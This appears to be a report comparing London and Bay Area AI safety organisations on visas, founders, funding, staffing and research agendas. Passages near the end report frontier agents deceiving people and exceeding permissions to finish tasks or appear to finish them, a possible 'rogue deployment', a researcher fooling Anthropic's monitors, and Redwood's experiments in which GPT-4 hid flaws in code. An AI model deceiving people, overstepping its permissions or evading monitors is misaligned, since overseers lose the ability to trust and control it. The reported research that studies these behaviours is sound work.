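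The usual American work visa for graduates is the H-1B, and only an employer can apply for it. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus another 20,000 to people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). When employers ask for more, as they normally do, the government holds a lottery. The O-1, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery, but the applicant has to prove an exceptional record.

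| Visa | Employer needed? | Lottery? | Timing | Government charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Talent (Britain) | No | No | Any time of year; usually weeks | About £770, plus £1,035 a year for health care |
| Skilled Worker (Britain) | Yes, with a licence | No | Any time of year; usually weeks | Similar, plus charges on the employer |
| H-1B (United States) | Yes | Yes, for most companies | Enter in March, start in October | Roughly $2,000 to $4,000, apart from the disputed fee |
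| O-1 (United States) | Yes, or an agent | No | Any time of year; weeks or months | Usually under $2,000 |

The British figures are 2025 rates, and none of the figures includes lawyers' fees. Suppose that in November a small London company with a sponsor licence offers a German researcher a three-year job. The researcher could probably start early in the new year, and the government would charge roughly £5,500. A San Francisco start-up that relied on the H-1B would have to wait for the March lottery. If it won, the researcher could start in October, eleven months after the offer. Otherwise, the start-up could try again a year later.

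An American employer may also face a charge many times larger. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications. Twenty states challenged it and a federal judge struck it down, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (June 2026). In July an appeal court refused to revive it. The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

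Anderson (2026) reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that Trump renewed the original order in September even though the courts had blocked it. Pavithran wrote in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that the renewal left employers unsure what they would have to pay. A large AI company can afford such a fee, but for a start-up it could equal much of a year's salary.

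These fees came too late to influence the founders who chose London between 2018 and 2023. The lottery already existed, however, and made it hard to plan a three-month course, because a visa might arrive in October or not at all. That is enough to explain why LISA called the British rules favourable. LISA thought they were a particular reason why programmes such as ARENA, LASR Labs and the MATS extension ran regularly in London.

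A nonprofit research organisation in America may be exempt from the H-1B cap, and can then apply at any time of year without entering the lottery. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, offers in its *Research Scientist* job advertisement to sponsor visas for people who work there in person. It also hires remotely in most countries through a local company that acts as the legal employer. The lottery therefore gives a company such as Conjecture more reason to avoid California than it gives a nonprofit.

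Apollo offers to sponsor visas in San Francisco too, and lets staff transfer between its offices. The American L-1 visa, which has no lottery, lets companies transfer managers or specialists from a foreign office. The employee must normally have worked for the company abroad for at least a year. A London office can therefore be a route into America for people who could not go there directly.

LISA also did not mention that most EU citizens have needed a visa to take a job in London since Britain left the European Union's single market at the end of 2020. The German researcher in the example would not need one in Paris or Amsterdam. Easier visas may explain why a founder who wanted to hire Europeans preferred London to San Francisco, but not why that founder preferred London to a city in the EU. The founders must have had other reasons for choosing London, such as the English language, existing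 colleagues, DeepMind or the British government.

### Britain's changing rules

British ministers spent 2026 trying to attract skilled workers while making it harder for many migrants to stay permanently. In June the government promised to refund visa fees for fast-growing companies that hire from abroad (Koopman, 2026, *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups*). In August it allowed more than 100 companies to recommend people for the Global Talent visa, reportedly a first for private firms (Alencar, 2026, *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*). The list includes AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*), which are both much larger than any organisation at LISA.

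The October Budget changed the salary thresholds for Skilled Workers and expanded the routes for overseas graduates. Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* also lists a longer period, now six months, before a skilled worker's visa is cut short. The extra time matters to people who join small organisations, which may run out of money. In America, an H-1B worker who loses a job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

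The rules on permanent settlement are moving the other way. In November 2025, the Home Office proposed to decide separately when a migrant and their spouse or partner could settle. It softened some of its plans a year later, but Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, still expected them to affect how attractive Britain is to foreign scientists. Uncertainty about whether a partner could stay might especially deter researchers who chose London because of that partner.

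### Where the founders were before

A simpler explanation is that founders started organisations where they already lived or worked. The table shows where some of them had worked or studied.

| Founder | Organisation | Earlier place |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie Cargill | Longview Philanthropy | London, as a barrister |
| Sophie Dannreuther | CLTR | London, at the Cabinet Office |
| Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama | Holistic AI | London, at University College London |
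| Connor Leahy | Conjecture | Munich, as a student in 2019 |
| Peter Garraghan | Mindgard | Lancaster, at the university |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | London, at Conjecture |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | Tübingen, for a doctorate |
| Andrea Miotti | ControlAI | London, at Conjecture |

Six of these nine people had worked for a London employer or university. This is roughly what one would expect if founders tend to stay where they already live, which would explain the choice of London without appealing to visas or AI companies' offices. But an employer's address is imperfect evidence of where someone lived, especially at Conjecture, which let some staff work from abroad.

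Leahy and Hobbhahn do not fit this explanation, since both came from Germany. Hobbhahn lists a doctorate in Tübingen from 2020 to 2023 and a part-time fellowship at the research group Epoch until April 2023, the month before Apollo's launch. For Apollo, colleagues may have mattered more than home. Apollo said at its launch that many of the team had worked together before, and Sharkey and Beren Millidge had both come from Conjecture. Hobbhahn has not said publicly that this was the deciding factor.

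Conjecture is more important to London than its research record alone would suggest, because it employed founders of both Apollo and ControlAI and acted as fiscal sponsor for the local MATS and ARENA programmes. If Leahy, Black and Alfour had set it up in Berlin, some of these organisations might well have started there instead.

This kind of growth reinforces itself, because a founder who arrives now can find an office, experienced staff and possible partners, most of which were missing in 2019. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists London among the five cities where most AI safety talent is concentrated, along with San Francisco, Berkeley, Oxford and Washington. Founders' reasons for staying in London today may have little to do with why the first ones went there.

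### Offices in America

London's organisations still needed people and funding from California. In 2022 Conjecture's team spent about a month in the Bay Area, when many other researchers were also visiting. According to its anonymous critics, three or four of its staff regularly worked from Lightcone's offices, and about 11 on the busiest day. The team looked for funding, met researchers and held a party for a couple of hundred people, most of whom worked on AI safety. The trip is good evidence that many of the people Conjecture needed to know were in California, but the company evidently thought a long visit was enough, since it then returned to London.

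Apollo decided to open a permanent office in San Francisco. Its earlier advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* offered a job only in London, in person except in rare cases, but it now recruits for San Francisco as well. Apollo explained why it opened its Washington office but not why it opened the San Francisco one. The new office is close to OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo's main investor, any of which might be a reason. Apollo was expanding rather than leaving London, since most of its staff remained there.

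The AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it cannot move its headquarters abroad and already has the best possible access to the British government. It still opened an office in San Francisco. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons: to hire more talented people, to work closely with its American counterpart, and to have more contact with AI researchers. LISA recommended London for almost the same reasons. Both places have talent, officials and colleagues, so an organisation based in one has a reason to open an office in the other if it can afford to.

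Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a similar arrangement. It has advertised for a *(Senior) Research Fellow* with a desk in Oxford or Berkeley, or the option to work from elsewhere.

### Geoffrey Irving's return to California

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI, later becoming its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a move back to the Bay Area "for family reasons" and a plan to start a nonprofit there. Irving had mixed feelings about leaving, called AISI a favourite job and urged other researchers to apply. Nothing in this account suggests that Irving thought London was a bad place for the work.

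The nonprofit is Resolution, first called Sequent, which aims to find stronger grounds for confidence that a superintelligent system would be safe. Its founders include two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They are basing the team in Berkeley because they argue that science goes fastest when talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly", though that reason would apply equally to a building in London.

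Resolution also lets some researchers work remotely from London and Melbourne. Even founders who care this much about sharing a building have made exceptions, which supports what LISA said about people who can't or won't move. The drawback for London is that the leadership, and probably most of the new jobs, will be in California.

The American foundation Coefficient Giving agreed to grant Resolution up to $160 million within six weeks of their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money helped Resolution grow, but it does not explain why Resolution chose Berkeley, because Resolution announced its base there before it announced the grant. The foundation has also funded much of the work in London, so founders do not have to move to California to receive its money. Living near funders might still make a first conversation easier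 to arrange, as Conjecture seems to have believed in 2022.

### How far the record goes

The evidence is strongest for three reasons. Policy groups and campaigners need to be near the government they want to influence. Several founders already worked in London or had colleagues there. Some researchers could not or did not want to move to America, which made it possible to build technical teams in London and practical to run short courses there. The AI companies' offices and Britain's AI safety institute probably helped London's organisations to grow, but they opened too late to explain why the earliest ones chose London.

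All of this evidence comes from people who chose London. A founder who considered it but settled in Berkeley, Paris or Toronto would not appear in LISA's announcement or the table of founders, and might have rejected London because of its rents, its visas or its distance from investors. Irving's departure is the best-documented case of someone leaving to found an organisation elsewhere, but his family reasons are little evidence of why others did so. A survey of applicants to the main funders could fill this gap by asking which cities they had considered and why they rejected the ones they did.

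## Funding, legal form and staffing compared

The London organisations that relied on donations depended heavily on American donors. The table compares seven of the organisations and gives the year of each figure. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main source of money | Latest income or amount raised | Staff | Who can remove the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
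| Conjecture | Private company, closing since March 2026 | Venture investors | About $10m raised (2022, critics' estimate) | 20 (2024) | The founders, who held most of the votes (2022) |
| ControlAI | Company limited by guarantee; American 501(c)(4) | Donations | — | 9 to 15 (2025–26) | The British company's guarantors; the American nonprofit's board |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Grants until 2025, now also investors and customers | $315,000 in grants (2026); investment undisclosed | About 35 in London and 3 in San Francisco (2026) | A board with three seats (2026) |
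| CLTR | Company limited by guarantee | Grants | £4m over three years (2024); $432,000 (2026) | 15 (2024) | Its guarantors |
| Longview | American 501(c)(3) with a British subsidiary | Grants for running costs | $15.96m grant (2024) | 35 (2026) | The American nonprofit's board |
| Faculty | Subsidiary of Accenture since March 2026 | Sales to businesses and government | — | About 400 (2026) | Accenture |
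| LISA | Charitable company | Grants | £1.27m grant (2025) | 5 (2025) | Its trustees |

None of these amounts is a full year's income, so they can't be used to rank the organisations by size.

The last column depends partly on company law. In Britain, a company's members can remove a director by a simple majority vote. Conjecture's founders held most of the votes, so nobody else could remove them. The members of a company limited by guarantee are its guarantors, who in a small nonprofit are often the directors. An outsider would need to know who the guarantors of CLTR and ControlAI are to judge how easily the heads of those organisations could be removed. The online directory openCharities lists LISA as a charitable company, and the Charity Commission can remove a charity's trustees for serious misconduct. Apollo Research's board could replace its chief executive, but Apollo did not say in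 its January announcement how many votes the founders had kept.

### How much of the donated money is American

Two grant databases cover most of the known donations. One belongs to Coefficient Giving, whose older records use the name Open Philanthropy. Its office is in San Francisco and its main donors are American, so this section counts all of its grants as American.

The other needs more care because the Survival and Flourishing Fund passes on money from several donors. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian. But the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, provided $769,000 of a 2023 grant to CLTR, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, began giving through the fund in 2026. The fund names the source of each grant, so their contributions can be separated. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

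| Recipient | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund, American donors | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | 22,252 | 0 | 1,372 | 23,624 |
| CLTR | 5,119 | 772 | 4,905 | 10,796 |
| Apollo Research | 3,714 | 306 | 903 | 4,923 |
| LISA | 3,444 | 0 | 0 | 3,444 |
| Conjecture | 1,149 | 0 | 0 | 1,149 |
| **Total** | **35,678** | **1,078** | **7,180** | **43,936** |

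The American share is therefore (35,678 + 1,078) ÷ 43,936, or about 84 per cent. Coefficient Giving alone accounts for 81 per cent.

Without Longview, the American share falls to 71 per cent. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to Longview. About nine-tenths of the money was for running costs, and some of the other grants had nothing to do with AI. One paid for work on nuclear security and two for events about far-UVC, ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs.

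Of the five, CLTR has the most even split between funders. Tallinn has given it almost as much as Coefficient Giving has, whereas every grant to LISA in the table came from Coefficient Giving.

The largest omission is ControlAI. Press reports name Tallinn as a backer, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to the group, so any money from Tallinn must have reached it by another route. Several other sums are also missing:

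- **Conditional money.** The fund has pledged CLTR $688,000, and Coefficient Giving up to about $4 million, if other donors give too.
- **Smaller funders.** Founders Pledge gave CLTR $100,000 for opinion polls and press work to defend Britain's position on AI safety. Manifund's grantmakers agreed to give Apollo $300,000.
- **FTX.** Its Future Fund reportedly gave Longview $15 million, which would add about a third to the total.
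- **Industry money.** Apollo is one of 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grant was for monitors that detect scheming without looking inside a model.

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier AI companies, including some whose models Apollo tests. Apollo's 2025 rules forbid it to take grants from those companies. Money from a pooled fund is less direct than a grant from a company, but donors who care about Apollo's independence would want to know how much Apollo received.

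The total could also be slightly too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some recommendations may never become grants. The record of one of Conjecture's four grants, worth $223,569, comes from a secondary database, Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*.

These gaps have a limited effect on the overall result, because donors outside America would need to have given another $29.6 million to bring the American share down to half. But without Longview, $8.7 million would be enough, and a few large gifts to ControlAI could make up much of that.

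Like many other AI safety groups, the London groups rely on Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a comparison of funders that relies partly on guesses, estimates that the foundation gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, against $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview may be starting to change the balance. Its website put the money it had directed at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. A shift towards Longview would reduce dependence on one foundation, but not necessarily on American funding, since Longview also has offices and donors in the US.

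### What each kind of income encourages

An organisation that relies on grants has to convince a small number of people. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the funder decides how much to trust each evaluator. An applicant can do well even if only a few evaluators strongly support it. In 2025, one group of evaluators recommended $527,000 for CLTR, a second recommended $38,000 and a third recommended nothing.

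A funder can cut or end its support when a grant comes up for renewal. CLTR has won money in seven of the fund's rounds, but the unconditional part fell from $1,083,000 in 2024 to $432,000 in 2026. A new matching pledge of $650,000 would restore almost exactly the 2024 total if CLTR can find other donors. The fund hopes such pledges will make recipients less dependent on it, and it gives applicants that accept them a higher score. A group with one dominant donor also has little to gain from publicly criticising that donor's priorities.

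Venture investors look for a market that could become very large. They can't demand their money back if they lose interest, so a company is fairly safe until it has spent what it raised, when it may suddenly be in trouble. Conjecture raised most of its known capital in 2022 and struggled to raise more the next year. Founders who will soon need another round have a reason not to say that their market is small or their product works badly. Radical policy opinions may be less of a problem, at least for founders who control the votes, since Conjecture called for a ban on superintelligence while venture investors owned part of it.

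A government contractor earns its fee by delivering what officials specified, on time. The end date is known from the start, and the contract can be short. Faculty's three safety contracts each lasted less than five months. The department may also control publication. A supplier that hopes for more work will hesitate to criticise the ministry that hired it, even when the contract allows it to.

Customers pay to solve their own problems, which may not be the ones the founders set out to work on. Leap Labs, for example, began with AI safety grants and found its market among scientists who wanted to explore their data. Sales income can stop when a subscription or contract ends, and losing one large customer may hurt a small company immediately. A seller is also in an awkward position if it has to advise a customer not to use the AI system at all.

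Several sources of income protect an organisation only if they are unlikely to fail together. A bad year for technology shares could at the same time hurt venture investors, business customers and donors with wealth in technology companies. Government contracts would probably be less affected, but they are short.

### Staff and pay

Job titles make it difficult to count researchers and engineers separately. On its *About* page, Apollo Research gives the title "Member of Technical Staff" to both Jérémy Scheurer, who works on the science team, and Rusheb Shah, who works on infrastructure and security. Of the eight people featured on the page, three work on governance, two on science and one on infrastructure, and the other two are the chief executive and the chief operating officer. These eight are a poor guide to the proportions among nearly 40 staff, but they show that Apollo now has policy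 specialists and a product team as well as researchers.

The proportions are a little clearer elsewhere. ControlAI's three or so parliamentary advisers made up between a fifth and a third of its staff. Ten of the 35 people on Longview's website (29 per cent) work in AI grantmaking. *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 13 (37 per cent), perhaps because it includes people who advise donors. In early 2025, LISA's five employees ran a research centre, and the researchers there worked for its tenants. Faculty has roughly 400 people, more than ten times as many as Apollo, but most of them do ordinary commercial work, and there is no reliable figure for the size of its safety team.

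The leaders of CLTR and Longview came from the civil service, law and banking, while the technical groups and ControlAI drew their leaders more from one another, especially from Conjecture.

People also move from these groups to their funders. Jake Mendel, a former research scientist at Apollo, now makes grants for technical safety work at Coefficient Giving, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A grantmaker who has done the research can judge it better than most outsiders. But Coefficient Giving is Apollo's largest known donor, so Mendel would have a conflict of interest in any decision about Apollo.

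Pay is the least documented part of the comparison. In April 2026, Apollo advertised for a part-time finance associate in London at £220 to £280 a day. *Finance Associate*, an AI-written summary of the advertisement on the Effective Altruism website, says the post would become salaried within three to six months, at the equivalent of £40,000 to £50,000 a year full-time. The daily rate would come to £48,400 to £61,600 over 220 working days, so the salary is a little under a fifth lower, though an employee also gets sick pay and a pension.

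The difference in pay from the Bay Area is unknown without a 2026 advertisement for a similar job at a nonprofit there. Even an exact match for this post would reveal little about researchers' pay. Apollo competes for researchers with frontier AI companies and has struggled to match their salaries.

### Does becoming a company solve the funding problem?

Conjecture and Apollo both sold shares to overcome the limits of philanthropic funding, but at different stages. Conjecture was a company from the beginning and took investment before it had a product or any results. Apollo ran on grants for its first two and a half years. By the time it took investment, it had tested models for the leading AI companies and knew they wanted more tests.

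Although Conjecture had investors, it spent much of 2022 trying to win over grantmakers. It had the overheads of a grant recipient, but all four of the Coefficient Giving grants in the table were for training that it hosted, and none was for its own research. The largest, $457,380 in October 2022, supported the London programme for MATS scholars, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*. Another paid for a four-week course to teach 20 people how to secure advanced AI systems, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

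In November 2022, Conjecture announced a separate brand for its products, Lemma Labs. Longterm Wiki also lists an award to Conjecture for cognitive emulation from ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, but gives no amount. This was probably one of the small awards ARIA gave a few teams to help them prepare bids for a much larger one. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single grant of £18 million, more than twice what Conjecture is thought to have raised in 2022. But ARIA wanted the money to go to a new team or to a new nonprofit affiliated with an existing organisation, which put companies like Conjecture at a disadvantage.

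Apollo has had more success so far. Investors offered more than it wanted to raise, and it can now sell a monitoring product as well as evaluations. But it still takes donations. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $315,000 for the new company's work on scheming and governance, nearly all of it from Moskovitz. One of Apollo's investors, Macroscopic Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants for AI safety and also invests for profit.

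Two companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form. Conjecture was raising money when FTX collapsed, and few businesses were then using AI agents that needed monitoring. Its research was also harder to sell. Still, the two histories suggest that becoming a company helps an organisation that already has something customers want. Basic research and advice to governments have few buyers, so donors still have to fund them, whoever does the work.

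The case for starting as a company is also weaker than it was. Connor Leahy turned to venture capital partly because grantmakers in 2022 rarely offered tens of millions of dollars at once. *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, and the foundation has promised up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley. A founder with Leahy's ambitions could now reasonably ask donors first, although few applicants will get an offer like Resolution's.

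Apollo's choice will be tested more when it has spent its first investment and must rely on sales, new investors or further donations. The results it publishes about its customers' models may affect all three.

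## Research and policy agendas compared with the Bay Area's

If London itself shaped what these organisations work on, they should differ from similar Bay Area groups in some consistent way. Five pairs, each matching a London organisation with a Bay Area one, provide a rough test. In four pairs, both organisations still operate. The fifth pair compares the work of Conjecture and Redwood Research in 2022 and 2023.

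| London and Bay Area groups | Aim of the London group | Aim of the Bay Area group |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and METR | Find out whether and why models scheme | Find out what AI agents can do, and whether developers could lose control of them |
| ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Persuade legislators to prohibit superintelligence | Persuade the public and governments to halt it, and design the treaty |
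| Longview and Coefficient Giving | Bring in new donors and advise them | Spend a large fortune, mostly one couple's, as well as possible |
| LISA and Constellation | House researchers and training courses | House researchers and run fellowships |
| Conjecture and Redwood Research | Build AI systems with predictable limits | Make AI safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm |

### Apollo Research and METR

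METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for a measure of AI ability called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no reliable record. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times.

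To find that length, METR fits a curve to the results. One way of writing the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If k were 1, it would succeed at two-thirds of tasks half that long and at 80 per cent of 34-minute tasks. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

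METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to its fundraising page. The measure gave people outside the companies a simple way to follow progress, but newer models have nearly exceeded its range, and METR now considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable. To keep up, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

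Apollo's scheming tests measure whether a model deceives people, rather than how long a task it can complete. Judging the danger requires both kinds of result, because a model that can complete long tasks might be honest, and one that lies constantly might be too incompetent to do much damage.

The two groups have moved closer together since 2025. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down, but expected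 this to change within months. In the attack on Hugging Face two months later, OpenAI lost track of agents it had launched itself, so the case was similar but not quite a rogue deployment.

METR based its view of the agents' motives largely on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own tasks. It put less weight on artificial tests of the agents' tendencies, which were Apollo's speciality. Apollo had by then given such tests a lower priority too, so the two disagreed less than it seems. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

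Apollo has a monitoring team, and METR also studies monitoring. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes.

Apollo and METR differ more clearly in their funding than in their subject matter. Apollo charges the companies it tests. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it accepts no payment from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. METR can therefore publish an unwelcome opinion without risking a fee. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because it thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was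 too small and badly framed (METR, 2026). Like Apollo, METR still needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models.

### ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, is much older than any of the London groups. From 2000 until about 2022, it mainly did technical research on how to build AI more intelligent than people without causing a catastrophe. It then decided that the world was heading for disaster and turned to warning others. According to MIRI (2025), it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its communications team had roughly seven people.

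MIRI and ControlAI have almost the same goal, but they start with different audiences. MIRI's main effort in 2025 was a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI says members of Congress have called it valuable to their thinking. In 2026 MIRI added a daily news channel, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs and privacy to try to reach people who don't yet worry about extinction (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

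ControlAI focuses first on legislators, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 of them, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It also had one employee each in Canada and Germany. It involves the public mainly to put pressure on politicians. ControlAI (2026) reports that constituents in Britain and America had sent more than 160,000 messages through its tools by January.

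The two also draw the line in different places. The British bill that ControlAI wrote defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the authorities. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement between the United States and China that instead limits the computing used to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* gives the limits in floating-point operations, the individual sums that a chip performs:

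- Above 10²² operations, inspectors must monitor the training.
- Above 10²³, further training of an existing model is forbidden.
- Above 10²⁴, all training is forbidden.

States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored building. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would reach the monitoring limit in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the level at which training is banned, so an unmonitored cluster within the size limit could not break the ban in any useful time.

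Inspectors could check such limits much more easily than they could judge whether an unfinished system might one day subvert the state. But the limits would also stop far more than superintelligence. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the maximum. Under MIRI's agreement, a company would have needed special permission to train GPT-4, whereas ControlAI's bill leaves officials to decide where the restrictions begin.

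MIRI's draft is also harsher about enforcement than ControlAI's public plan, which mentions sanctions and inspections. If sanctions and other measures fail, the draft would allow states to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence, even in countries that have not signed. No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI did not expect one to do so immediately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since presented it to an academic audience in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

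The campaigns overlap in practice. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified in the same series of Canadian parliamentary hearings as Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy, and ControlAI says its work led to the hearings.

### Two funders and two research centres

Coefficient Giving and Longview support many of the same kinds of project, including technical safety research, policy work and training. Coefficient Giving has far more money of its own and can create a research area by announcing that it will fund it, while Longview has to persuade a donor first. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them.

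This difference comes from whose money each funder distributes. It has been narrowing, since Coefficient Giving changed its name in 2025 partly to show that it wanted to work with more donors. Longview may still be useful where Coefficient Giving, the larger foundation, is absent. METR's incomplete list of supporters includes Longview's pooled funds but not Coefficient Giving.

Constellation, in Berkeley, is the closest equivalent to LISA. It grew out of Redwood Research and provides offices for researchers from several organisations, including Redwood and METR. It also runs the Astra Fellowship, which pays people to spend several months on a project with an experienced mentor. According to Constellation, more than 80 per cent of the first group went on to full-time work in AI safety. This figure can't be fairly compared with ARENA's much lower one, which was taken on the last day of its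 courses, because Constellation counted later and its fellows were further along in their careers.

The research at each centre reflects its tenants' interests, and neither centre has an agenda in the sense that Apollo or METR does. LISA has focused more on courses that other organisations run, and Constellation on its own fellowships and visiting researchers, though a founder could have chosen either arrangement in either city.

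### Conjecture and Redwood Research

When Conjecture launched in 2022, its founders thought Redwood Research was the existing group closest to them in spirit. Both wanted to work on aligning systems built with current methods, and both ran experiments on language models.

Redwood, a nonprofit founded in Berkeley in 2021, first tried to make a model extremely reliable at one narrow task. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), its researchers took a model that continued stories and trained a filter to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They paid people to find injuries that the filter missed, then trained it on those mistakes. This raised the time people needed to find a new mistake, using a tool that helped them look, from 13 minutes to 26. Like Conjecture later that year, Redwood publicly acknowledged that its early work had fallen short of its hopes.

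By the end of 2023, Conjecture and Redwood had both stopped relying on their ability to make a powerful model trustworthy. Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, which would replace the general model with a chain of limited components. Redwood developed AI control, which keeps the general model but assumes that it may be trying to cheat. In Redwood's first experiments, GPT-4 wrote computer programs and sometimes tried to hide a flaw in them. The weaker GPT-3.5, which the researchers trusted because it was less capable, rated how suspicious each program was. People then inspected the few most suspicious programs, since they did not have time to read them all.

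AI control spread further than cognitive emulation, probably because companies could apply it to models they already had instead of having to build their products differently. Redwood also published its methods, while Conjecture kept most technical details secret.

Funding and the founders' choices explain this difference better than location does. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, so Redwood could offer its results to anyone. Conjecture had raised about half as much from investors and needed something to sell. Its founders also chose to be secretive.

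### Three possible differences between the cities

The most plausible difference between the London and Bay Area agendas is that London groups do more work aimed at government. ControlAI spends more of its effort on meeting legislators than MIRI does. Conjecture lobbied officials, while Redwood mostly addressed researchers and AI companies. LISA advertises that it is near government ministries. There is no clear difference between the organizations in the other two pairs.

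Californian groups lobby too. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco co-sponsored SB 1047, a state bill on the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. MIRI directs most of its lobbying at the federal government, and it submitted comments on a Senate bill about evaluating AI risks. METR suggested priorities for the White House's AI Action Plan and belongs to a Californian task force on cybersecurity.

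Britain also has its government and its largest technology industry in the same city, unlike the United States. An American who wants to advise senior officials full-time would go to Washington, as the Horizon Institute did. Comparing London with the Bay Area alone therefore leaves out the American groups most like CLTR. Including Washington would remove much of the difference, and Apollo's decision to open an office there suggests that being near government matters in both countries.

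London and the Bay Area both have organisations that evaluate AI models. Apollo does this in London, and METR was doing it in Berkeley before Apollo existed. London also has several firms that sell tests to ordinary businesses, such as Advai and Holistic AI, although some have since moved towards America. Conjecture and Apollo both worked on interpretability in London, though it is supposedly a Californian speciality, and Leap Labs started as an interpretability company.

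None of the London organisations trains frontier models, and neither do METR, MIRI or Redwood in the Bay Area. Building such models takes billions of dollars, which none of these groups has. The Bay Area seems different only if Anthropic, whose founders left an existing company over safety and chose to train large models themselves, counts as an AI safety organisation. By that standard, London has Google DeepMind, which trains some of the world's largest models.

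### Founders, funders and dates

Research and policy agendas can move between organisations with the people who pursue them. Lee Sharkey took his interpretability work from Conjecture to Apollo and then to Goodfire in San Francisco. Both London companies gave interpretability less attention after he left, though Conjecture had already changed direction by then. Miotti and Leahy similarly took their opposition to superintelligence from Conjecture to ControlAI.

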